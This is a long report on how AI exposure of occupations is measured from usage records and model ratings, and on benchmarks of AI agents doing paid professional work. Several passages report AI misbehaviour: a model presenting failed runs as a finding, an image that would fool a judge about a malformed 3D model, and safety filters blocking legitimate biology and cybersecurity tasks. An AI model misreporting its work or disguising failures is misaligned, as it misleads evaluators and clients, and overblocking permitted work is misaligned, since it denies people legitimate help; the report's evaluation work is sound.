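Microsoft has since repeated the exercise on a product that people use at work. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified work activities in 105,000 conversations from February 2026 with M365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Between 82% and 89% of Copilot's use is for work. No employee could see the conversations, and only totals covering at least five users at five organisations left the secure system. Almost a quarter of prompts asked for edits to existing text. Nearly half of the activities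 that consultants perform didn't appear in the consulting firms' use. Counts and colleagues present such gaps as the next frontier for business AI, a reading that suits Microsoft because it sells the product. Consultants may have no use for a chatbot in some of those activities.

### Whose work is it?

All of these measures assign a request to the occupation that normally does the task, even if the person asking has a different job. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report allows a comparison of the two because it linked a survey of about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions. Computer and mathematical workers made up roughly 30% of respondents, about the same as their share of Claude use, although they are 4% of American workers. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Managers evidently use Claude a great deal, mostly for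 other work such as writing and analysis, which observed exposure counts toward writers and analysts.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) analysed more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from Americans who had stated their job when they signed up for a business account. A model classified the messages, and no person read them. About 61.5% concerned generic work that most jobs share, such as writing emails. Of the rest, 43.5% concerned tasks from an occupation other than the sender's. That share was 56% for legal staff and 77% for customer experience staff. Among these tasks from other occupations, marketing and engineering were the most common. The sample covers only eight groups of occupations and leaves out ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations. The study doesn't calculate an exposure score for each job.

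If a salesperson uses AI to calculate some financial data, the request raises the observed exposure of a finance job. The records don't show whether the finance department lost that work or whether the salesperson would otherwise have gone without it rather than ask finance for help.

The product affects how much people delegate. In June Anthropic compared Claude Code, its programming agent, with its chat and Cowork products, rating how much freedom users gave Claude on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and about two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork and one prompt in Claude Code. Since Massenkoff and McCrory give automation twice as much weight as augmentation, a task's exposure score could rise when its users switch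 products, even if the model and the task stay the same.

Uses also differ in size, which a count doesn't measure. A conversation about building an app involves more than three times as much text as the median conversation, and a typical explanation involves about a fifth as much.

A later Anthropic study, released on November 5, 2026, examined 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. Data analysis was the most common use, making up 33.7% of the sessions, compared with an estimated 27.6% of researchers' working time. The scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data above data analysis in importance to their results.

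### What one company's records miss

A score of zero in Anthropic's data can mean that AI is no help with a task, that people have been slow to try it, that too few people do the task for it to reach 100 uses, or that people use a different AI tool. The last possibility is the most serious for the professions. Mouchel and colleagues give the example of lawyers, who often rely on specialist legal services. If such a service runs on another developer's model, Anthropic has no record of its use. Massenkoff and McCrory include requests that companies' software sends directly to Anthropic, so their data can cover some specialist products built on Claude. Google's data has a larger gap, because Iscenko and colleagues had no access to the content of paid requests to Gemini from other companies' software, where much business use would appear.

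Estimates also depend on the size and source of the sample. Anthropic's first study, in 2025, estimated that about 4% of occupations used AI for at least three quarters of their tasks. Iscenko and colleagues estimated 3% for Gemini. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), which anyone can check because it uses public chat logs, found 0.4%. A small sample of chats can easily miss rare tasks, so the lower figure may reflect the sample more than actual AI use.

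Because of the feasibility test, a task that raters marked 0 in early 2023 can't score above 0 on observed exposure, however many people now use Claude for it. The test discards only about 3% of use, so it probably has little effect on the 2025 figures. The effect will grow as AI takes on work that the raters thought impossible, which is the kind of change a usage measure should detect. Observed exposure also can't serve as an independent check on β, because it is calculated partly from β.

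Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the results. It owns the product, holds the records and employs both researchers, and its model sorts the conversations and estimates how long each task takes. Outsiders can download the resulting scores for tasks and jobs, but they can't examine the conversations or test the sorting. Massenkoff and McCrory also call observed exposure a measure of "AI displacement risk", although a record of someone using Claude doesn't show that anybody lost work.

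A survey avoids most of these problems, because it can ask workers about any AI product and lets them state their own occupation. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) uses the Real-Time Population Survey of American workers. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who perform them. Gemini's records also show wide but shallow use. People use it in 68% of occupations, and for 21% of the tasks in the median occupation with any use.

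## Why exposure measures disagree, and which occupations they agree on

The 2023 scores came from human raters and GPT-4. Researchers have since repeated the exercise with newer models, and the results depend heavily on which model does the rating. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the 2023 instructions and the same O\*NET tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, and the models agreed on between 57% and 73% of task labels.

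The gap is wider for individual occupations. One model put 3% of occupations in the high-exposure group and another put 51% there, according to *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account from Northwestern University, where two of the three researchers work. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini ranked them much lower. The models' ratings also differed for advertising managers and chief executives.

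Yin and colleagues then ran the same employment study with each model's scores, using difference-in-differences, a standard method that compares how employment changed in more exposed and less exposed groups after some event. For individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold depending on which model did the rating. For counties, one set of scores gave a statistically significant negative effect on employment, and another gave a positive effect that was not significant. A paper that used only one rater could therefore have reported either result. Yin and colleagues recommend that researchers always report results from several models. They also object that using a language model to estimate the reach of language models is circular. If a new model given the old instructions produces higher scores, it is hard to tell whether AI has improved or the new model just rates more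 generously.

Michelle Yin adds that the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other", but that probably isn't true of every pair. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) combines five sources into one corrected score and finds that GPT-4's and GPT-5's ratings each have a correlation of 0.96 with it. The two models' ratings must therefore correlate with each other at no less than 2 × 0.96² − 1, or about 0.84. But both models come from OpenAI, so the result doesn't show whether Claude's and Gemini's ratings agree.

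The instructions may affect exposure scores as much as the choice of rater does. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) instead asks models to rate how feasible it would be to train AI on each task by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Three models from three developers, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, produced occupation scores that correlated at about 0.97. All three ranked computer and mathematical jobs first, office and administrative jobs second and construction last. So language models can agree closely when the question suits them. The 2023 question requires raters to distinguish E1 from E2, and people and GPT-4 barely agreed on that distinction. The three models could still share blind spots, so their agreement doesn't prove that their scores are accurate.

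Scores built from usage records depend on which platform supplied the records, much as other scores depend on the rater. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) changed only the platform in an employment study, and the estimated effect changed by a factor of 1.9. Records from one company's consumer and business products gave effects with opposite signs, because the people who use the two products do different jobs.

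Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* points out that researchers can't yet compare the predictions with outcomes. Until they can, they can't settle these disputes by showing which scores were right, but they can find out which design choices change the results most.

### Credit for software that doesn't exist yet

Mouchel and colleagues, at MIT, designed a new index for this purpose. Seven models from six developers, all free to download, rated every task on O\*NET's list. Three things changed from 2023:

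- The instructions describe a 2026 chatbot that can browse the web, fill in forms and work in ordinary office software with the worker's own login. E2 now covers only tasks that need something more, such as a custom connection to a firm's systems.
- Each model sees up to five relevant passages from a collection of about 53,500 news articles and research abstracts, along with six facts about working conditions in the occupation, such as how often people talk face to face.
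- The model has to split the task into two to five steps and label the whole task according to the steps that take the most time.

Under the last rule, a task doesn't count as exposed if AI helps only with a small drafting step and the worker spends most of the time on something else.

Mouchel and colleagues combined the seven sets of ratings in two ways. The first weights every model equally. The second uses the weights that bring the combined score closest to Claude's usage records. Because 92% of tasks in those records have no counted use, this fit favours whichever model gives the lowest scores. Alibaba's Qwen3 got 51% of the weight, and two models got none.

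To separate the effects of the evidence and the weighting, they also ran the models without the passages and working conditions. They then counted American workers in occupations that score above 0.5, using 2021 employment figures. With equal weights, the count was 69.0 million without the evidence and 39.0 million with it. With fitted weights, it was 49.9 million without and 30.1 million with. The largest of these counts is more than twice the smallest, although the same seven models rated the same tasks. The 2023 scores give 36.2 million.

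Most of the difference from 2023 is in tasks that need extra software. GPT-4 had put 41.4% of tasks in the E2 and E3 classes, while the seven new raters, once they had the evidence, put 12% to 24% there. Six of the seven gave E1, the class for tasks a chatbot can speed up on its own, to more tasks than GPT-4 had.

How much these tasks count depends on δ. The invented job from the section on scoring, with 50% of its time in E1 tasks and 30% in E2 tasks, has a score of

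$$0.5 + 0.3\,\delta$$

At δ = 0 the job scores exactly 0.5, so a count of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 leaves out everyone who holds it. At any higher δ, such as the usual 0.5 (a score of 0.65) or 1 (a score of 0.8), the count includes them all. The score of a job made up entirely of E2 tasks changes more with δ, because that score equals δ.

Across the whole economy, this choice has a huge effect on the number of workers in occupations above 0.5:

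| δ | 2023 scores | New index, equal weights | New index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

On the 2023 scores, the share of workers above the line rises more than thirteenfold, from about 4% in the top row to about 57% in the bottom row. Average exposure rises less than fourfold, from 0.146 to 0.557. The count jumps because many office jobs consist mostly of E2 tasks and cross the line at about the same value of δ. Headline counts of exposed workers depend on both the line and δ, but readers rarely learn what either one is.

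Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can determine the right value of δ, because it depends on the purpose of the index. Someone planning to retrain workers next year should probably use a low value, since they care about what AI can speed up now. A student choosing a forty-year career has reason to use a high one. A founder looking for a product to build would care most about E2 tasks.

Even the ranking of occupations depends on δ. At the usual δ of 0.5, the fitted index and the 2023 scores put occupations in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. At a δ of 0, the correlation is only 0.54.

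### The occupations that moved most

Some occupations rose sharply on the fitted index at the usual δ. Paralegals went from 0.53 to 0.86, and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. (The 0.53 differs slightly from the 0.500 given earlier, probably because the two calculations weight the tasks differently.) Both jobs involve a lot of reading, searching and summarising. GPT-4 had mostly labelled this work E2, but a chatbot with a web browser can now speed it up by itself.

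Court reporters' exposure score fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and general paediatricians' fell from 0.48 to 0.05. The new raters generally gave lower scores to work that happens in person and in real time, such as inspecting a building site, negotiating a labour agreement or presenting a case to a jury. The court reporters' new score is the more questionable of the two, because AI can transcribe speech well and a low score makes sense only if the court insists on having a person in the room.

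Records of Claude use offer a partial test of these revisions. Mouchel and colleagues took the tasks that the 2023 raters considered feasible and measured how often a task that people use Claude for scores higher than one that they don't. This happens 54% of the time with the 2023 scores and between 64% and 67% of the time with the four versions of the new index, compared with 50% by chance. The new ratings are clearly better on this test but still far from good.

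The upward moves look sounder than the downward ones. Of the tasks that GPT-4 had labelled E2, Claude's records show use for 26.2% of those that the fitted index raised to E1, compared with 13.6% of those it left at E2 and a nearly identical 12.5% of those it lowered to E0. The fitted index also gives E0 to nearly a quarter of all the tasks that people use Claude for, including preparing and delivering chemistry lectures, which it scores at 0.00. Such tasks often combine writing with work that AI can't speed up, and people can find Claude useful without halving their time. The seven raters are small models judging what much larger ones can do, and nobody with experience of the jobs has checked their labels.

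Fitting the index to Claude's records also shifts exposure towards better-paid jobs, because Claude's users are mostly knowledge workers. Among the lowest-paid fifth of workers, the share in occupations scoring above 0.5 falls from 4.7% on the 2023 scores to 0.5% on the fitted index. Among the highest-paid fifth, it rises from 34.2% to 38.4%. Mouchel and colleagues therefore recommend the equal-weights version to anyone who wants to measure what AI can do rather than who has adopted it.

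### Other thresholds and other yardsticks

The 50% time-saving threshold is also a choice. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) lowered it to 25% and asked models for the probability of each label instead of a single label. Its list of tasks came from a survey in which British workers rated the importance of up to 44 activities in their own jobs, so two people with the same job title can get different scores. In 2023–24, 94% of jobs had some exposure but only 13% scored above 0.5. Workers whose score was one standard deviation higher were 12 percentage points more likely to say they used AI at work. Older measures did not significantly improve that prediction.

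The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, measures exposure without considering time. *The OECD AI exposure measure* describes an index that compares what current AI can do with what each occupation requires across nine cognitive, social and physical domains. The difference is called the "AI Capability Gap", and a smaller gap means the job is potentially more exposed. The gap is smallest for routine information processing, administrative work and tasks that people can write down as rules. It is largest for jobs that depend on judgement in context, understanding other people, complex decisions and responsibility.

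This design avoids δ, because nobody has to imagine a product. It can also show which kind of AI a job is exposed to, such as language models or robots and machine vision. A β score can't make this distinction, because the 2023 instructions covered only language models and images. Like Felten's abilities-based measure, though, the index matches abilities, which doesn't show that AI speeds up any particular task. The OECD intends the index as a guide to the next five to ten years and says actual effects will depend on adoption, regulation and how firms organise work.

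### The Bureau of Labor Statistics' four bands

BLS combined five of the measures instead of choosing one. The three theoretical measures are the 2023 scores, Felten's abilities measure, and one by Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang, who put the 2023 questions to the older model GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two usage measures come from Claude's and Copilot's records.

The five measures use different scales, so BLS converts each score to a percentile rank, which is the share of occupations with a strictly lower score on that measure. It then takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and, separately, of the two usage ranks. For example, an occupation ranked at 0.55, 0.80 and 0.90 on the theoretical measures and at 0.40 and 0.70 on the usage measures has medians of 0.80 and 0.55. A clustering algorithm then forms the four bands by grouping occupations with similar pairs of medians. For 211 of the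 4,155 combinations of occupation and source, the source had no score, so BLS estimated one from the other sources and the occupational group.

Percentile ranks remove much of the problem that Yin and colleagues found, because they stay the same even if one rater scores every job twice as high as another does.

But the five sources provide less independent evidence than they seem to. Two of the three theoretical measures use the same 2023 questions. The median of the three always lies between those two, so Felten's measure can hardly change it when they agree. Anthropic's measure also depends on the 2023 ratings, through its feasibility test. In a 2026 working paper, Rai argues that Felten's measure and GPT-4's ratings largely measure how much of a job is thinking rather than manual work. If so, they would agree with each other even if neither captured anything specific to AI.

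According to The News International's *High-paying jobs booming despite heavy AI exposure* (2026), 206 of the 831 occupations are in the "very high" band, and more than 100 of those have a median salary of at least $75,000. TechInformed names customer service representatives and web developers among the 206. BLS projects that employment will fall by 5% for customer service representatives and rise by nearly 4% for web developers by 2035, so the band alone is a poor guide to either job's future. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* lists four areas where the agency expects the effects of AI to concentrate: computer and mathematical work, arts and media, business administration and legal services.

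### Where the measures agree and where they split

The occupations in this table rank near the top on measures with quite different designs.

| Occupation | Where it ranks high | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | Second in Claude's records; near the top in Copilot's; "very high" at BLS | Office jobs as a group score lower on Mouchel and colleagues' fitted index than in 2023 |
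| Programmers and web developers | Computer jobs are the highest group on β; programmers are first in Claude's records; web developers are "very high" at BLS | Copilot's records put computer jobs just behind hotel porters and concierges |
| Writers, interpreters and translators | Second and third in people's 2023 ratings; near the top in Copilot's records | Many of the people who ask AI to write or translate have other jobs |
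| Telemarketers | 0.792 on β; at or near the top on Felten's 2023 measure and on Frey and Osborne's forecast | All of these are estimates made without usage records |
| Financial analysts and examiners | Analysts are near the top in Claude's records; examiners are second on Felten's 2021 measure | The evidence comes from two neighbouring jobs |

Most of these workers deliver text, code or figures through a screen or a telephone. Measures from before and after ChatGPT agree that telemarketers are exposed. Frey and Osborne looked for jobs that need little dexterity, originality or social skill. Reading a sales script needs little of any of these, and it is also easy for a language model.

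The measures split over another set of occupations, and the reasons are usually identifiable.

| Occupation | High score | Low score | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegals | 0.86 on Mouchel and colleagues' fitted index | 0.06 in Copilot's records, for legal support workers | Whether legal research needs a special product; law firms rarely use a free chatbot |
| Lawyers | Near the top on Felten's measure | 0.17 in Copilot's records, for lawyers and judges | Writing briefs scores 1.00 on the fitted index and presenting a case in court scores 0 |
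| Court reporters | 0.96 in 2023 | 0.21 on the fitted index | Whether somebody has to be in the room |
| Accountants | Highly exposed according to Claude 4.5 | Much lower according to Gemini 2.5 | The rater, since the questions and tasks were the same |
| University teachers | Near the top on Felten's language-model measure | 0.00 on the fitted index for chemistry lectures | Preparing a class or teaching it |
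| Water treatment operators | First on Webb's patent measure | 0.125 on β | Machine learning that runs a plant, or a chatbot |

For lawyers and teachers, exposure varies within the job, which the averages don't show. A lawyer who mostly writes briefs, for example, has a more exposed job than a trial lawyer. Teaching ranks even higher in records of actual use. In Steele and Cruz's measure, based on Claude and ChatGPT use, jobs that help or teach people were the most exposed of six broad types, largely because so many people ask Claude for lesson plans. But the people asking mostly use Claude as a helper and do the teaching themselves.

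Webb's patent measure disagrees with nearly every other measure. Its correlation with the combined score in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* is only 0.07. That doesn't make Webb's measure wrong, because four of the five sources behind the combined score are language models' ratings, so the other measures were bound to agree with that score more.

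Measures also differ on whether well-paid or badly paid jobs are more exposed. Steele and Cruz found that exposure falls as salaries rise in Frey and Osborne's forecast, shows no pattern with pay in a 2018 measure of suitability for machine learning, and rises with pay in the four newest measures they compared. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief, likewise reports that older indicators pointed to repetitive, lower-paid work and newer ones to analytical, administrative and managerial jobs. The newer pattern is more relevant to language models, and it is one of the few findings that hold across raters and usage records. Steele and Cruz averaged five measures and found above-median pay and exposure in management, finance, computing, engineering, law and education. Office and administrative work was also highly exposed but paid less. Healthcare practice had the most jobs with high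 pay and low exposure.

*Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) notes that plumbers rank near the bottom of several measures, but that software can still take over paperwork and planning in such jobs. Mouchel and colleagues say the news articles and abstracts they use cover AI in offices much better than AI in physical work, so low scores for physical jobs partly reflect a lack of documented cases.

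## How well AI completes paid professional work, domain by domain

Exposure scores are based on raters' opinions or on counts of what people ask a chatbot to do, so they do not measure whether the AI's work is good enough to send to a client. Since 2025, several organisations have tested this directly by giving AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) assignments that a client or employer would normally pay for, then judging the results.

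These tests use a different standard from β. The 2023 raters gave credit to a task if a person with a language model could do it in half the time. In the tests, the agent works alone, so a draft that would have saved a lawyer three hours can fail because of one wrong clause. A job can therefore be highly exposed even if agents fail most of its tasks.

### Agents against professionals

The most widely used test of this kind is GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that OpenAI released in September 2025. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, OpenAI took the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP and chose the best-paid occupations in each that people do mostly on a computer. OpenAI reports that the professionals who wrote the tasks had over 14 years of experience on average and based the tasks on real work products such as legal briefs and engineering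 blueprints.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes some of the tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quotation in Excel that meets World Health Organization standards. In another, a service representative at a government agency answers an email about a retirement savings plan. Professionals took about seven hours per task on average. To grade a task, an expert in the field compares two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the model and one by a professional, and picks the better one or calls a tie. In February 2026 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%.

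GDPval no longer separates the best models well. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training and test data for AI developers, has extended it with new tasks and published scores for both versions:

| Model | Original public tasks | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
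| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Every model scores 13 to 27 points lower on the extended version. Mercor's tasks may be harder, but Fable 5 ranks last of the five models on the public tasks and first on the extended version. That reversal is easier to explain if developers trained the other models on material resembling the public tasks. Mercor sells new expert-written tasks, so it has an interest in showing that the public ones are no longer a good test.

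GDPval is also tidier than office work because each prompt comes with all the files the model needs, whereas an employee would have to find them among many others. Brand and Burnham add that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has now passed. One task involves analysing the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects in 23 domains that clients had already paid freelancers to do. It was built by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers. The freelancers had each worked at least 2,000 hours on Upwork. The projects took them about 29 hours on average and cost the clients about $600. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's from the viewpoint of a reasonable client. The automation rate is the share of projects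 on which they consider the agent's work at least as good.

When the Index came out in late 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, gives 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Reports at the time put Fable 5 at 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the judges had assessed only 218 of its projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The 16.1% corresponds to 35 of those 218 projects and 15.8% to 38 of all 240, so the Center probably finished the grading later. All of these models have newer successors, which would probably do better.

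Part of the rise comes from a better setup for the agents. In the first tests they had one hour per project and few of the programs a designer would use. By July they had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it had no more objections or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. If Fable 5 always spent the full amount, each acceptable project would cost about $950, more than clients paid freelancers on average. The actual cost would be lower, and much lower for a client who could tell in advance which projects the agent would get right.

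Whether agents succeed does not depend on how long the job is. They can finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't yet transcribe music reliably or test a video game by playing it in real time. The Center published three examples of Fable 5's work and judged that a client would reject all three. In one, the client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone looked careless. For another of the projects, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

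A judge who looked only at the picture would have been fooled, which affects how far we can trust AI graders. The Center built an AI judge and tuned it to match people's verdicts on earlier models, but it was far too lenient on newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human judges passed 6.25% and 8.3%, respectively. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

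The projects also cover a narrow range of remote work. Judges had to be able to assess each one by looking or listening, so the Index leans heavily towards design, video, audio and 3D modelling. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work, and rates the quality of the test "Not enough info". Only ten of the projects are public.

### Marking the work against a checklist

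Comparing two pieces of work takes experts a lot of time. The alternative is a rubric, a list of specific things a good answer must contain. Mercor uses rubrics in APEX-Agents, a test of work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals in these fields wrote its 480 tasks, and an AI judge checks the answers. Brand and Burnham think an AI judge is reasonable here because the rubrics mostly concern facts.

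In one task, the agent must decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. Its folder also contains another client's files and other countries' privacy laws, and it has no web access. Experts who tried a sample of the tasks took about two hours each. About 90% of the tasks call for a text answer rather than a file, so the agent rarely has to produce a finished document.

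In February 2026 the best score on APEX-Agents was 30%, for Claude Opus 4.6. By late September Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 68.6%, with margins of error of about five points. Mercor moved to version 1.1 of the tasks between those dates, so some of the increase may reflect changes to the test. Opus 5.5 leads Mercor's separate tests of accounting, with 61.8%, and software engineering, with 67.6%.

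The judge compares each answer with a rubric, not with a professional's answer, so a score of 75.5% doesn't mean that agents match professionals three quarters of the time. A lawyer might also miss some of the rubric's points. Each task also comes with clear instructions and needs no conversation with a client or colleague, so the score doesn't mean that agents can do three quarters of the work in these professions.

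Epoch AI tried to include more of that context by testing models on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research project design. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that each model received about the same context as a new employee, plus its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

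*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. Hong and colleagues regard 65% as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

Many of the mistakes were errors of judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a chart despite being given many examples of Epoch's style, while Epoch's own designer drew a clean, simple one. Models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis.

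Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI ability, met the standard for employees. But the researchers had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step.

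These tasks come from one small research organisation, so the scores are weak evidence of how AI would do at a bank or a law firm, but the graders know exactly what they would accept from a colleague. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes an earlier, smaller trial of the same idea, in which a researcher had Claude Opus 4.5 analyse data and write an article. The researcher found that the result looked fine on the surface but would rather have rewritten it from scratch. They put the chance of an AI doing this task well enough at 5% by the end of 2026 and 50% by about late 2028 or early 2029.

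### Choosing domains by return on AI

Every domain in GDPval was chosen because its sector is large. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, thinks this is the wrong way to choose them. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mainly from sectors where the best models earn a high return, not evenly from across the economy. On that view, much of a test based on share of GDP or on O\*NET's list of occupations covers work where a better model makes little difference.

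Their own test, GDPx, launched at the beginning of November 2026. It has 206 tasks in 11 domains:

- chip design and hardware design
- materials science and biology
- finance, quantitative trading and law
- software engineering and cybersecurity
- alignment, which is research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend
- recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to improve AI

Government, real estate and insurance are deliberately absent. In a follow-up article, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) add that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2, let alone that of a more expensive successor.

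This is a good argument about how to track the best models, since testing an expensive model on routine insurance enquiries reveals nothing if a cheap one already answers them. It is weaker as a guide to where AI will change the most work, because a firm may find a task more attractive to automate if a cheap model can do it. Customer service and office administration, which score high on most exposure measures, don't appear in GDPx, while two of its 11 domains consist largely of work that AI companies do for themselves. Finance and law were included because an agent that could do them well would be worth a lot, and agents could barely do them when GDPx launched.

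On SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 12.0%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%. Almost every model scored zero in finance and law. By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%.

Some low scores reflect safety filters rather than ability. OpenAI and Anthropic block potentially dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity, and their filters sometimes block legitimate GDPx tasks too. Kan and colleagues think weaker filters probably explain why Gemini 4 Carbon came first in biology at launch. A company building for biologists therefore has to consider which tasks a model's developer blocks as well as how capable the model is.

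### Length of task

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time skilled people take to do it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 on its tasks, which are largely software work. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and publicly available models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

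The method assumes that models fail more often on longer tasks. If $P$ is the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, METR in effect fits the line

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a - k\log t$$

and finds the time at which $P$ is one half, which is $h = e^{a/k}$. The larger $k$ is, the faster success falls with length. If $k$ is zero, the model does equally well on short and long tasks, and $h$ has no value.

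When the Center for AI Safety tried time-horizon analysis on freelance projects, it found that success stayed flat or rose slightly as the time the freelancer had taken increased. The Center concluded that the measure doesn't fit this kind of work. The 27-hour horizon is close to the 29 hours that an average project in the Remote Labor Index took, but that doesn't mean agents can now do half of those projects. Time horizons are useful for judging what AI can do in software, but much less so in video editing or architecture.

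### Why scores for law run from 75% to zero

The tests differ on nearly every point that affects a score.

| Test | Source of the tasks | How the work earns credit | Best score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Written by professionals | Experts prefer it to a professional's work, or call a tie | 74% in February |
| Remote Labor Index | Real freelance projects | Judges rate it at least as good as the freelancer's | 15.8% in July |
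| APEX-Agents | Written by bankers, consultants and lawyers | An AI judge checks it against a rubric | 75.5% in September |
| Epoch AI's test | The staff's own work | Share of rubric items met | 65% in October |
| GDPx | Written with 14 specialist data companies | Pass or fail by default in finance and law | 19.3% in November |

The 75.5% score on APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and law together, so it isn't strictly a score for law. But a model that failed every legal task could have reached it only if law were a small part of the test. Most of the gap between this score and the zero on GDPx comes from how the two tests choose and mark their tasks.

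All-or-nothing marking has a very large effect. Suppose a legal memo has to get $n$ points right, and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its average rubric score is $p$, but the chance of a perfect memo is

$$p^{\,n}$$

With $p$ at 0.9, the model gets a ten-point memo completely right 35% of the time and a twenty-point memo 12% of the time. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the drop is usually less steep, but it is still large. Surge AI, another company that sells data to AI developers, tested models on professional PDFs from ten fields, including finance and law. GPT-5.5 met 76.76% of the criteria but got everything right on only 25% of tasks. The highest share of tasks with everything right has since risen to 33.4%, for Gemini 4 Neon, on Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*. On a harder test with thousands of messy input files, Artificial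 Analysis found in June that Claude Fable 5 had the best rubric score of any model but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks.

In Epoch's test, the leading models met 65% of the rubric, but they would have scored zero on an all-or-nothing basis because Epoch would have sent back every piece of work.

GDPx's default marking has the same effect in finance and law, so Kan and colleagues switched to partial credit to see differences between models in those two domains. Which score is more useful depends on the buyer. A lawyer who plans to read and correct a memo cares about partial credit, while one who wants to send it to a client unread needs the all-or-nothing score.

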